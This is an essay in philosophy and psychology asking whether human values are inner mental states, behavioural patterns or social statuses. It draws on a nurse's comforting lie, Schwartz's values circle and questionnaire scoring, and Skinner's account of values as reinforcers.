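# Whether human values are real mental states or products of behaviour and language

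## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists and social scientists use the word "values" for what a person or group treats as important across many situations, such as honesty, security, loyalty or independence. People use values to explain conduct, for example by saying that a man turned down a job because security matters more to him than money. It is less clear what the word refers to in such explanations. It may refer to states inside a person that help cause the action, or to the consequences that taught the person to act that way. It may instead refer to a pattern that an observer can find in years of conduct, or to a commitment that exists only among people who share a language. All four answers have had serious defenders and are still disputed.

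Social scientists have used the word "values" so loosely that the word itself settles little. In *Values*, a pair of encyclopaedia articles, the sociologist Robin Williams lists interests, pleasures, duties, desires, needs and aversions among the word's meanings, and the anthropologist Ethel Albert doubts that any one definition would satisfy every investigator. The definitions of some terms below therefore rest on a choice, though not an arbitrary one.

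### A nurse and a comforting untruth

A nurse tells a colleague that she values honesty, and means it. Later that shift, a frightened relative asks her whether a patient will recover. She knows the outlook is poor, but she says he will be fine. The next day she finds the relative and apologises for not telling the truth.

She made her statement to the colleague without consulting any record of her own conduct, and most people would take her word for it. A theory of values first has to explain what, if anything, would make the statement true and how she could know it.

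The lie seems to go against the nurse's statement, yet few people who heard the story would conclude at once that the statement was false. Albert holds that values are by definition distinct from conduct, because a community needs sanctions only if its members can fall short of its values. She also observes that even where people treat truth as the highest value, they generally applaud a lie that saves a life or prevents needless suffering. So the lie might be a breach of the nurse's value, an exception that the value already allowed for, or a case in which kindness outweighed it.

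The apology is odd in a different way. Nobody had caught her, and owning up was unpleasant. She treated the lie as something she had to answer for, even though she may well have thought it was right when she told it.

The last and hardest of the four is her future conduct, meaning what she will tell the next relative who asks. Once an act is known, it is easy to find a value behind it. "She cares more about kindness" fits the lie, and "she cares about honesty after all" fits the apology. An account that fits every act afterwards but does not predict the next one explains rather little.

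### Valuing a thing and its being good

Whether a person values honesty is a separate question from whether honesty is good. A historian can report that a royal court valued rank above mercy without judging whether it was right to. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) sets out the convention that most psychologists follow. Value in the singular is a quality that an object has or that someone attributes to it, while values in the plural are the broad goals, principles and ideals that people consider important. The dispute about mental states and language concerns values in the plural, or values as held.

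Valuing something also differs from believing it to be good. A person can call a medicine good without wanting to take it, a point that *Philosophy and Value* credits to the philosopher Thomson. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, argues that each can occur without the other. Someone may judge the Icelandic sagas valuable but have no emotional investment in them. This need not be irrational, since people can recognise the worth of far more things than they have the time or emotional capacity to value.

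The reverse direction is more contentious. Kubala starts from Samuel Scheffler's account, on which a person values something for its own sake only if she meets four conditions:

- she believes that it is good, valuable or worthy;
- she is susceptible to a range of emotions about it;
- she is disposed to experience those emotions as appropriate;
- she is disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

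Kubala then describes Rafael, who thinks that professional sport is a waste of time. Rafael is living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup and gets caught up in it. He watches the matches, learns about the players, is downcast when Germany loses and doesn't think it silly to feel that way. When asked, he still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. He meets every condition except the belief, and Kubala concludes that he values football anyway. A defender of Scheffler can reply that Rafael must hold the belief implicitly. Kubala answers that the only grounds for ascribing this belief would be Rafael's emotions and motives, so they come first in the explanation.

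This case is invented and persuades only those who share the verdict on Rafael. Philosophers disagree about what valuing is. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* cites David Lewis's proposal that to value something is to desire to desire it, and Michael Smith's proposal that valuing is essentially judging good. But if Kubala is right, people can value things without knowing it, so a sincere denial does not settle whether someone values something, and presumably neither does a sincere claim to value it, like the nurse's.

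### Desires, preferences, attitudes and norms

A desire is a wish for some object or state, and people have many desires they would rather not have. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn distinguished values from desires in a 1951 definition that many social scientists adopted. He described a value as a conception of the desirable, meaning what one ought to want rather than what one does want. A value can be explicit or implicit, can belong to an individual or a group, and influences "the selection from available modes, means and ends of action", as quoted in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. The nurse may badly want to avoid the relative's question, but avoiding it is not one of her values. Values can also produce desires, as in Williams's example of a person who wants to be rid of the pangs of a neglected duty.

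A preference ranks options, such as tea over coffee. Economists largely gave up trying to measure utility and used such rankings instead, and some of them call a good's position in the ranking its "value". Williams would count that position as an evaluation, a report of how someone rates an object, which he distinguishes from the standard people use to rate it. For example, "Industrialized countries place a high value on formal education" reports a rating, while "education is good because it increases economic efficiency" gives the standard behind it. Social scientists mostly need the standard, because it also applies to objects that nobody has rated yet.

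Attitudes have particular objects, such as a politician, a drug or a hospital's visiting hours. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist whose theory of values is the most widely used in his field, distinguishes values from attitudes and norms by their greater generality. But according to the European Social Survey (2023), a cross-national programme of opinion research, survey researchers make little distinction in practice between values and attitudes, and usually measure values with sets of attitude questions about topics such as religion, politics and work. A published finding about what people value may therefore be a finding about their attitudes.

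Norms are rules for how certain people should act in certain circumstances. One value can underlie many norms, and a norm can also be based on several values, as in Williams's example of the rule that a teacher must not show favouritism in grading, which may involve equality, honesty and humanitarianism. As a rule becomes more general, it gradually becomes a value, and "Be honest" is a borderline case. It has the grammar of a norm, but unless people also know what counts as honest in a given situation, they learn from it only that honesty is desirable. A hospital's rule about who may disclose a prognosis would be a norm, and the nurse might obey it without valuing honesty at all.

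Steinert also contrasts values with traits, which are enduring tendencies to think, feel and act in certain ways. People may cite a trait to explain what they did ("I'm shy"), but they do not usually cite one to justify it, as they do with values, which they take to be reasons. "I value honesty" can therefore both explain and justify an action, often at once, and a theory that accounts for only one of these uses is incomplete.

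### Three senses of "real"

Albert wrote that researchers were turning the old question of whether values are "real" and have "causal influence" into specific, testable hypotheses. Her wording combines two questions, because "real" has at least three senses in this debate, and a value could be real in at least one of them without causing anything.

A value is real as an inner cause if it is a state of the person that helps to produce what she does. Oyserman (2015), in *Values*, gives a typical definition from psychology when she describes values as "internalized cognitive structures that guide choices". Realism about values, in the present debate, means the belief that held values are inner causes and that they exist before anyone asks about them. (Philosophers also speak of realism about value when they mean that some things are objectively good, which is a different matter.)

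A value is real as a pattern if a person's conduct is consistent in a way that supports predictions, whether or not anyone has noticed the consistency. Philosophers usually describe this in terms of dispositions. Dry sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water. Similarly, a person may be disposed to speak up when a colleague misreports a dose, even on days when nobody misreports one.

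A value is real as a status if having it consists in being treated by a community as having it. Club membership is a status of this kind. It brings privileges, but examining a member's brain or habits would not reveal it. Jennifer Croissant, in a later encyclopaedia article on values, describes a theory of deviance with the same structure. Labelling theorists argue that no act is deviant in itself, and that other people, particularly powerful groups, make it deviant by labelling it so. This theory can be extended beyond deviance to the label "values honesty". Colleagues who count the nurse as committed to honesty rely on her reports and reproach her when she lies.

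Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, separate the inner state from the pattern. On what they call the surface-account, to value something is to have the characteristic dispositions to a sufficient degree. These include dispositions to feel and deliberate as well as act, so a surface theorist need not be a behaviourist. On the layer-account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. The dispositions are normally effects of that state and evidence for it, but they are not the valuing itself.

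Jahn and Beck's test case is Barak, a devoted partner who sinks into depression. He stops trying to resolve tensions, barely reacts to his partner's good and bad news, and no longer gives her needs any special weight, yet he still says sincerely that he values the relationship. A surface theorist concludes that he no longer values it, while a layer theorist can say that he does because the representation survives. Jahn and Beck answer the objection that depression merely masks dispositions Barak still has by distinguishing the disposition to attend to a partner's needs from the disposition to attend to them when not depressed. They admit that even surface theorists disagree about which of these counts. The same difficulty arises for the nurse, because a disposition to tell the truth differs from a disposition to tell it when it will not crush somebody.

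Anyone who identifies the value with the pattern of behaviour also can't say that the value causes the pattern. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of Brad, who is quick to behave jealously. People say that he behaves this way because he feels jealous. If his jealousy is only the tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause the pattern, since nothing causes itself. The same would be true of honesty.

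A value can exist as a status without being a mental state or a pattern of behaviour. A profession can count a new nurse as bound to honesty from the day she registers, before she has had time to show any pattern and regardless of what is in her head. A pattern can also exist without the status, as Rafael's interest in football did before anyone, including him, had recognised it. A theorist may give different answers for different kinds of value. Schwartz treats personal values as beliefs that motivate action but, as Steinert reports, regards cultural values as latent features of a society that are not located in individual minds. The definitions also allow someone to accept all three senses together.

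### Behaviourism, functionalism and eliminativism

Much of the argument about inner causes developed around behaviourism, which was very popular among psychologists from about the 1920s through the middle of the century. The name covers several doctrines, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes.

Methodological behaviourism is the rule that psychologists should study behaviour and not mental states, because mental states are private and science needs public evidence. John Watson, its best-known advocate, wanted a psychology that could predict and control behaviour. A psychologist can follow the rule without denying that the nurse has values inside her.

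Logical behaviourism, also called analytical behaviourism, is the doctrine that ascribing a belief or desire to someone means describing what she would do in various situations. Mental words can therefore in principle be translated into words for behaviour. Critics object that the translations have to include further mental words. For example, arriving at the dentist's at two o'clock shows a belief about the appointment only if the person wants to be on time.

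Radical behaviourism is B. F. Skinner's philosophy. Skinner accepted that people have private thoughts and feelings, and he classed these as behaviour too. His objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to a functional analysis, by which he meant an analysis that relates behaviour to the environment and to a history of reinforcement. He therefore equated values with reinforcers, which are consequences that make the behaviour they follow more likely to recur.

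Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, which consists of its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. Functionalists keep the behaviourist's link between mind and behaviour but treat the state as a working part of the person. As Jahn and Beck point out, these roles often lie deep within the mind and connect only remotely with behaviour, so a functionalist about mental representations need not be a surface theorist about valuing.

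Eliminativism is the view that everyday words for mental states refer to nothing and that a mature science should drop them, as chemists dropped phlogiston. A logical behaviourist can accept "she values honesty" as a true statement about her behaviour, whereas an eliminativist would discard it. A theory of action can also drop values but keep other mental terms. *On the Other Side of Values* cites the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory as one that does without values, and notes the common reply that the concept may be flawed but still indispensable.

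### Where the views divide

The views differ, first, over whether action needs inner causes. They disagree about whether a complete explanation of the nurse's lie and apology must mention a state that represents honesty as important, or whether her situation and past would be enough. Everyone accepts that something goes on inside her when she lies. Skinner thought that citing inner activity explained one piece of behaviour by another and left both unexplained. His critics answer that a person's history affects what she does only through the way she represents it.

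They also disagree about whether values exist before people are asked about them. When the colleague asked the nurse what mattered to her, she may have reported something that was already there, or she may have worked out an answer on the spot, partly from the wording of the question. Even if the value was already there, it need not have been an inner state, since it could have been a way of acting. The answer matters to researchers because much of their evidence comes from questionnaires. Williams recommended checking what people say about their values against what they choose and what their community rewards and punishes.

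The remaining division is over language. The nurse's statement, lie and apology all required language, but that does not show that valuing itself does. Williams looks for values throughout selective behaviour, excluding only reflexes and the like, a definition so broad that infants and many animals would seem to qualify. Kluckhohn's definition is much stricter, since it requires a conception of what one ought to want. The lack of a particular word does not settle the matter either. According to Albert, few languages have a general term equivalent to "value", and the single Navajo word *hozoni* covers what English speakers divide into aesthetic, practical, spiritual, hedonic and ethical values. She still described a Navajo value system. The absence of a word cannot show whether the Navajo held those values in the form she gave them or whether her English vocabulary had split one value into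 five.

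## Values as inner states that guide choice

Realists about values say that the nurse valued honesty before her colleague asked, and that this helped cause her apology and will affect what she tells the next relative. Functionalism lets them say that to value honesty is to be in whatever state links what a person perceives to what she does in a certain way. This is a more modest claim than saying that she has the sentence "honesty is good" in her head, which realists need not suppose.

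### The job a value does

When the relative asks about the patient, the state makes the nurse notice that the question calls for a true answer as well as comfort. While she decides what to say, it makes her treat the falsity of an answer as a reason against giving it. If she gives a false answer anyway, it makes her uneasy, which leads her to plan how to put things right. The state also has typical causes, such as her upbringing, her training and seeing families cope badly with false hope.

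Her concern for honesty does not guarantee any of these effects, because it works alongside other states. Kindness, and perhaps dread of a scene, pushed her towards the lie. Her beliefs also mattered. If she had heard overnight that a doctor had already told the relative the truth, the same concern for honesty might have led to a different conversation, or to none. A functionalist therefore doesn't expect a value to produce a fixed set of behaviours. On this view, the same few states explain both the lie and the apology, because their balance shifted once the relative was no longer in front of her.

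A functionalist can say that a value causes behaviour, unlike someone who equates the value with a pattern of behaviour, because the functionalist treats the value as a state distinct from the behaviour it helps to produce. The functionalist definition leaves open what that state consists of. In a post on downes.ca (2024), a philosopher mentions two candidates, a stored representation of the form "X is good" and a neural structure associated with reward and learning, but prefers to identify valuing with dispositions.

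In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith gives a reason to think that such a state must be able to move people to act. People deliberate in order to act. If someone could judge an option desirable and then coherently think "so what?", deliberation would never take her from judging to doing. A separate desire to do whatever is desirable would not help, because something would have to connect that desire to her deliberation too. Smith infers that evaluating and wanting have some necessary connection.

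The connection can still fail. Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker, who observed that tired, ill or despairing people may see all the good they could do and lack the desire to do it. On Smith's view, someone who judges an act desirable is either motivated to do it or irrational. A realist can use this to say that Barak, the depressed partner, still values his relationship even though the state no longer has its usual effects. But the realist must then explain what the normal case is without defining it as the case in which the value has its usual effects. Otherwise no evidence could count against the claim that someone holds a value.

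### Wanting something and valuing it

A craving for a cigarette also directs attention, weighs in decisions and leads to plans, so a realist has to say what distinguishes valuing from merely wanting. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) describes a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, even though he sees no merit at all in doing so.

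Watson also compares two men who resist their sexual desires. One has decided that a celibate life will fulfil him most, but regards giving up sex as a real loss. The other believes that his desires are the work of the devil and thinks he is giving up nothing. Their outward conduct might be the same for years. Watson says the difference between wanting and valuing lies in the source of a want and its place among the person's other ends, and he doubts that anyone could easily define it in behavioural terms. The example is good evidence for realism but not decisive, since a surface theorist can reply that the two men differ in what they are disposed to regret.

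David Lewis's proposal that to value something is to desire to desire it tries to explain the difference using only desire. The squash player wants to hit his opponent but presumably does not want to want to. The proposal also handles Stocker's cases, because a nurse too exhausted to want to help her patients may still want to want to. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) makes this account of valuing the first part of a larger theory, on which something is a value exactly when people would tend to value it under ideal conditions. The larger theory is about what is good, and one can accept the account of valuing without it.

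An example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenges Lewis's view that valuing something is desiring to desire it. Course notes from Pomona College describe Frankfurt's doctor, who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but does not want to take the drug. He desires to desire the drug but plainly doesn't value it. Lewis's defenders could require that the person want the desire for its own sake and not for what it would teach him, but they would still be defining valuing in terms of desire, which philosophers have not agreed how to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that philosophers dispute whether wanting a drink of water and preferring mangoes to peaches are the same state of mind.

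In his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Frankfurt asked what makes a desire truly a person's own. His answer was a second-order volition, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. The doctor has no such volition about the craving. An unwilling addict has one against his craving, so he can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has desires but does not care which of them moves him to act.

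Other philosophers have extended this into an account of valuing, in which a person values whatever she desires with this kind of higher-order approval. Frankfurt did not, and according to *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* (Sayre-McCord and Smith, 2014), he argued that the idea of a desire of one's own cannot explain what valuing is.

Watson objects to Frankfurt that a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires too. Second-order desires are themselves desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Frankfurt had foreseen the regress and replied that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to a first-order desire. Watson calls this arbitrary. He adds that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, which makes higher-order desires unnecessary. People who wonder what to do usually ask which action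 is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on.

Watson holds that a person's values are the principles and ends she would say, in a cool and honest moment, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These make up her valuational system, which combines with her factual beliefs to produce judgements about what is best to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. The two systems must largely overlap, because never feeling inclined to act on a supposed value would be evidence that she did not hold it. When what moves her differs from what she judges best, she acts intentionally but against her values.

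This gives two accounts of the nurse's lie. She may have judged that comfort mattered more than truth just then, in which case the lie expressed her values. Or she may have judged that she should tell the truth and lost her nerve. The relative would have heard the same words either way. Her apology is not clear evidence either, because her guilt could be a habit from her upbringing. Watson describes people who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong and who still recoil from it, although they no longer see any reason to stay married. They may feel guilty and call divorce wicked, but he denies that they value staying married.

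Kubala's cases of Rafael and the Icelandic sagas count against Watson, since they show that a person can value something without judging it good, and can judge something good without valuing it. It would be odd for Watson to reply that Rafael merely wants to follow the football, because Rafael feels that his disappointment at Germany's defeat is fitting.

Michael Bratman keeps the idea of commitment without requiring a person to judge that the thing is good. He proposes that a desire is a person's own when she has a policy of treating it as a reason for action. A policy can also exclude a desire. A review of Bratman's *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes someone whose policy is to give his desire for revenge no weight when he decides what to do. A policy is a kind of intention, and intentions have to meet standards that desires do not. According to a review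 in Metapsychology of his later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman holds that a person can want two incompatible things but cannot intend to get both, and that someone who intends an end must also intend the means. So a policy is more than one more competing desire, and it organises a person's life over time. The nurse's policy of counting truth as a reason would explain why she went back the next day.

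Sayre-McCord and Smith raise a dilemma for Bratman. If the nurse has a policy of treating honesty as a reason but believes that it isn't one, it is hard to see why the policy should represent her own standpoint. If nobody could have the policy while believing that, then having it seems to amount to thinking that honesty is a reason, which returns Bratman to Watson's view.

Their own suggestion is that a person's beliefs and desires are her own when they are robust, meaning that they would survive new experience, information and reflection. A belief can be robust without good grounds. If a mother is confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and would explain away any evidence to the contrary, they count the belief as hers. A desire can also be a person's own without her approval. An alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to drink did not move her, yet it may be a central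 part of who she is. This theory explains what belongs to a person and does not yet explain what she values, but it suits a realist who thinks that people can discover their values and dislike what they find.

### From Rokeach to Schwartz's circle

Psychologists who treat values as inner states have mostly left these disputes to philosophers and asked which values people hold and how they fit together. Milton Rokeach set the pattern in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), where he defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one end-state of life, is preferable to its opposite. This definition is closer to Watson's view than to Lewis's, since it treats a value as a belief about what is better rather than a kind of wanting. Rokeach asked people to rank two lists of eighteen values each, one of goals in life and one of ways of behaving, such as being "honest".

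Schwartz adopted the idea that values matter relative to one another and added a theory of why some values conflict. In i2Insights' *Understanding values*, he traces values to three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. From these he derived ten values, which he later divided into nineteen. The table lists the ten in their order around a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction, at the top, on the circle.

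| Value | Goal | Parts in the nineteen-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Not divided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Not divided |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Not divided |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
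| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Not divided |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The nineteen-value version also includes face and humility. Face, the protection of one's public image, sits between power and security, and humility sits between conformity and benevolence. Schwartz could divide the values more finely and still keep the original ten because he regards the circle as a continuum of motives, just as a spectrum can be divided into seven colours or twelve. Kluckhohn's definition would exclude hedonism from the list because, as Williams points out in *Values*, it leaves out purely hedonic values.

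The order comes from what happens when people act on their values. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one act can serve both. A nurse who retrains in an unfamiliar specialty of her own choosing gets both independence and novelty. Values on opposite sides have opposed motives, so an act that serves one tends to work against the other. If she wins promotion by taking credit for her colleagues' work, she gains power but acts against benevolence. Schwartz says people can pursue opposed values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

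*Schwartz Value Theory* summarises the circle of values as two oppositions. Self-enhancement (power, achievement and hedonism) is opposed to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposed to conservation (tradition, conformity and security). Some values have more than one motive. Schwartz writes that achievement may control anxiety, because success by social standards is reassuring, and may also affirm a person's sense of competence.

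The nurse's dilemma fits the model badly. In Schwartz's original survey, "honest" and "helpful" are both markers of benevolence, so her truthfulness and her kindness fall under one value. The nineteen-value version separates caring from dependability but places them next to each other, as compatible. The two conflicted when the relative asked that question, though they may well be compatible across most of a person's life, and the theory gives little basis for predicting which one would guide her answer.

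### Scoring the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the ten values indirectly. Each item describes a person by what matters to him or her, such as helping the people nearby or being rich, and respondents say how much that person is like them. The European Social Survey uses a short form, which Schwartz (2023) describes in *Suggestions for the ESS core module from Shalom Schwartz* as 21 items that yield ten value indexes. The items, none of which mentions honesty, include three for universalism and two for each of the other values.

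Answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and researchers code them so that 6 means very much and 1 means not at all. They average the ratings for each value and then subtract the respondent's average over all 21 portraits:

centred score = mean rating of the value's portraits − mean rating of all 21 portraits

The following numbers are invented.

| | Nurse | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
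| Ratings of the two benevolence portraits | 5, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Mean for benevolence | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Ratings of the two power portraits | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Mean for power | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Sum of all 21 ratings | 84 | 105 |
| Mean of all 21 ratings | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Centred score for benevolence | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Centred score for power | −1.5 | −1.0 |

The colleague gave benevolence the higher rating, but she rated nearly everything highly. Centring corrects for this as if it were only a habit of using the top of the scale, and benevolence then stands out more among the nurse's priorities. This makes sense if values guide choices by their relative importance. However, a person who really did care more about everything would get the same centred scores as one who simply preferred high numbers. A score below zero means only that a value matters less to someone than her average value does, not that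 she rejects it.

Centring also creates some opposition between values by arithmetic alone. A person's ten centred scores add up to nearly zero, so if one is high, others must be low. If they added up to exactly zero and all had the same variance *s*², the variance of their sum would be 10*s*² + 90*rs*² = 0, where *r* is the average correlation between two values. So *r* would be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if the ratings had no structure. For this reason Schwartz advises researchers to use the uncentred ratings when they test for the circle. But the arithmetic could not produce the circle, because it affects all pairs of values alike.

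### The circle across cultures

One common test is similarity structure analysis, which plots items on a map, closer together the more strongly people's ratings of them correlate. If Schwartz is right, the points for each value should form a wedge, and the wedges should follow the order he predicted. Schwartz included such analyses in his proposal to the European Social Survey and reported results for the final scale in six national samples.

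By 2012 he could cite data from 82 countries, gathered with the portraits and his original survey. Many of the samples were made up of schoolteachers or students, but others were representative of a whole country. Resonate's *Cross-Cultural Evidence for the Theory of Basic Values*, a second-hand source from a company's help pages, counts 37 countries with representative samples and reports that the two main oppositions are present in almost all of them. Individuals differ widely in their priorities, but the average order of importance is surprisingly similar across societies. That similarity is a separate finding from the circle, which shows which values rise and fall together across people, and either could hold without the other.

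The original survey, however, which asks people to rate abstract words and phrases, did not produce the expected circle in some samples, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa. Schwartz and his colleagues suspected that the abstract format was the cause, and introduced the portraits partly for that reason. In 2001 they reported that the portraits produced roughly the predicted structure in South Africa and among Ugandan girls of 13 and 14. The evidence for the finer divisions is also weaker than the evidence for the two main oppositions. The European Social Survey has only two or three portraits for each value, so researchers who use it have often had to merge neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, because the answers did not separate them.

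### From the circle to inner states

These results give realists a reasonable argument. Nobody tells respondents about the circle, and no portrait mentions any other. Yet in dozens of languages, people who identify with the portrait of someone who wants to be rich tend to identify less with the portrait of someone who wants equal treatment for everyone. We would expect this pattern if each person weighs a limited set of motives against one another. It would be surprising if people made up their answers at random or merely agreed with whatever they read.

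But the correlations describe differences between people, while the realist's claim is about what goes on inside each person. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist will make more errors if she speeds up. Similarly, a population could show an opposition between power and universalism even if some of its members felt no tension between them.

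Schwartz's explanation of the circle also depends less on inner states than it seems to. In his account, values conflict because of the consequences of actions, and taking credit for other people's work harms them whatever the taker's state of mind. Anyone who acts consistently in a world with such conflicts, however she came to do so, would tend to give consistent answers about which portraits resemble her. The circle therefore shows that the answers are organised, but it fits both a person with an inner state for each value and one with only stable dispositions. Choosing between these would require other evidence, such as how well people's values predict what they do and whether their answers hold steady over time.

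Finding the same circle of values in two countries would not show that people there have the same inner states. Williams observes that people in one society may think of freedom only within the limits of obedience to authority, while people in another tie it closely to equality. He concludes that the two will not experience the same "freedom". Yet people in both societies might place self-direction opposite conformity, and the circle would look the same in each.

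## Skinner's view that values are reinforcers

B. F. Skinner thought that a person's stable dispositions come from their genes and from the consequences of their past actions. He believed that explaining dispositions this way does not also require an inner state that represents honesty or security as important. He developed this account in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953, reissued in 2014), in a 1956 debate with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, and in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971).

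### Operant conditioning

Skinner used the term "operant conditioning" for the process by which reinforcers strengthen behaviour. Food is a reinforcer for a hungry animal because the animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought the food. Calling food a reinforcer describes only what the animal does and how often, not whether it enjoys or expects the food.

A positive reinforcer strengthens behaviour that produces it, and a negative reinforcer strengthens behaviour that reduces or ends it. Skinner's example of a negative reinforcer is a hot sun. Someone who escapes the heat by moving under cover is more likely to do so again the next time the sun is hot. Negative reinforcement differs from punishment, which makes behaviour less likely, though people often confuse the two. Two people can also reinforce each other. When a parent nags a child into doing a chore, the end of the nagging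 reinforces the child's doing chores, and the finished chore reinforces the parent's nagging.

Skinner calls reinforcers that acquire their power through a connection with other reinforcers "conditioned reinforcers". Money reinforces behaviour only after people have exchanged it for other reinforcers, and Skinner says that attention, approval and affection usually need a similar connection. Conditioned reinforcers can work for a while even when no other reinforcer follows, as bad cheques and flattery do. Most of the consequences that affect honesty, such as a colleague's trust or a family's thanks, are conditioned reinforcers.

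Operant behaviour depends on what followed similar acts in the past, unlike a reflex, which depends on what comes just before it, as when a hand jerks back from a hot pan. Skinner compared the way consequences shape operant behaviour to natural selection, in which consequences preserve some variations and eliminate others. On this view, a nurse tells families the truth because of what truth-telling has brought her before, even if she seems to do it to keep their trust.

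Philosophers have disagreed about whether such an explanation still refers to a purpose. Jon Ringen thinks that it does, while Douglas Porpora objects that past reinforcement alone explains the behaviour. Rottschaefer (1982), in *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, sides with Ringen. He replies to Porpora that the laws of operant behaviour describe changes in how often someone acts over a period, and that these changes also depend on consequences still to come. But he accepts that the consequence of a single act does not govern that act. Therefore only the relief that earlier apologies brought can explain the nurse's apology, not the relief that followed it.

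### What people call good

Skinner wrote in 1971 that what a group calls good is what its members find reinforcing, which observers can establish as a matter of fact. He had told Rogers in 1956 that any list of values is a list of reinforcers, "conditioned or otherwise" (*Cumulative Record*, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021). On this view, Schwartz's ten values would be ten broad classes of consequence, including safety, novelty and status. Skinner could also accept Schwartz's explanation of the circle of values, since Schwartz too traces the conflicts between values to the consequences of acting on them.

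Nothing is good in itself in Skinner's view, because the same thing can reinforce one person's behaviour and not another's. Food, for example, reinforces behaviour only when someone has gone without it. According to *Variables of which values are a function* (Leigland, 2005), Skinner rejected the usual division between facts and values and treated both as matters of how behaviour interacts with its environment.

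Skinner offers one theory of both what a person values and what is in fact good, which removes a distinction that most psychologists keep. Some of the best-known objections to his theory concern only what is good. Even if those objections are correct, he could still be right that the values people hold are reinforcers.

### "I ought to be honest"

Skinner thought that sentences containing words like "should" and "ought" refer indirectly to contingencies (relations between a situation, an act and its consequences), although these words appear to mean more than that something is reinforcing. Ruiz and Roche (2007), in *Values and the Scientific Culture of Behavior Analysis*, give the example "one should follow the rules of traffic", which alludes to the police who enforce the rules and to the tickets and accidents that drivers risk by breaking them. Anyone can check the claim behind this "should",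 for example by counting tickets and accidents.

In Skinner's translation, the nurse's "I ought to be honest" would become something like "people here trust those who tell the truth and reproach those they catch lying, so if trust and reproach affect what I do, I will benefit from being honest". This adds an "if" that the original doesn't have. A nurse who didn't care how other people reacted could accept the translation and have no reason to be honest, but most people would say that she ought to be honest anyway. The translation accounts well for the pressure behind an "ought", but less well for the authority people think it has.

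Skinner's view also suggests an explanation of what she did. The relative's distress was a negative reinforcer, and saying "he will be fine" ended it at once, while any bad consequences of lying were distant and uncertain. The apology is harder to explain, since nobody had caught her. Skinner could say that lies had led to reproach often enough in her past that having lied became unpleasant in itself, and that owning up ended that feeling. What she tells the next relative would depend partly on how this one reacted. If he thanked her for her kindness and said she had no need to apologise, she would be more likely to lie again.

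Skinner says that scientists are by nature no more honest than other people, but that a scientist who hides a result that contradicts his theory can expect someone else to publish it within weeks, months or a few years, which will hurt his reputation more than publishing it himself. People don't face similar pressure when nobody can settle so quickly who is right. This explanation can be tested, since it implies that people will be more honest about things that others can soon check, such as a prognosis, than about things that nobody will ever check, such as whether a nurse really enjoyed looking after someone.

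None of this comes from a record of the nurse's life. Skinner called such accounts interpretations, meaning that they apply laboratory principles to events that nobody has controlled or measured. In a foreword to Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), the behaviour analyst David Palmer defends the practice with Skinner's own comparison to geophysics. Nobody has visited the earth's core, yet geophysicists use laws established in the laboratory to explain what they observe at the surface. The comparison is fair, but geophysicists can also test their accounts against seismic readings, and interpreters rarely have comparable evidence about thirty years of someone's upbringing and work. An interpreter who is free to suppose any past can explain why the nurse lied, and could also have explained her telling the truth. Skinner's account is therefore most informative when someone can change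 the consequences of a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Goods of the person, of others and of the culture

Skinner sorted goods into three groups. Personal goods, such as food and warmth, reinforce behaviour because of our biology. The goods of others affect a person's behaviour because other people reward her for providing them. The good of the culture matters to her only if the culture's practices induce its members to work for its survival. The nurse's honesty belongs mainly with the goods of others, because the relative gains most from a true answer and she is rewarded by how he and her colleagues react. Her honesty may also help preserve a hospital where people can rely on what they are told.

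Skinner compared a culture to a species, and the practices its members pass on to one another to the species' anatomical features. A culture survives if its practices help people get what they need and avoid danger, and Skinner made survival the test of a culture. He knew that this test could conflict with other values. In 1953 he wrote that some groups might be more likely to survive if they were unhappy, or if many of their members submitted to slavery.

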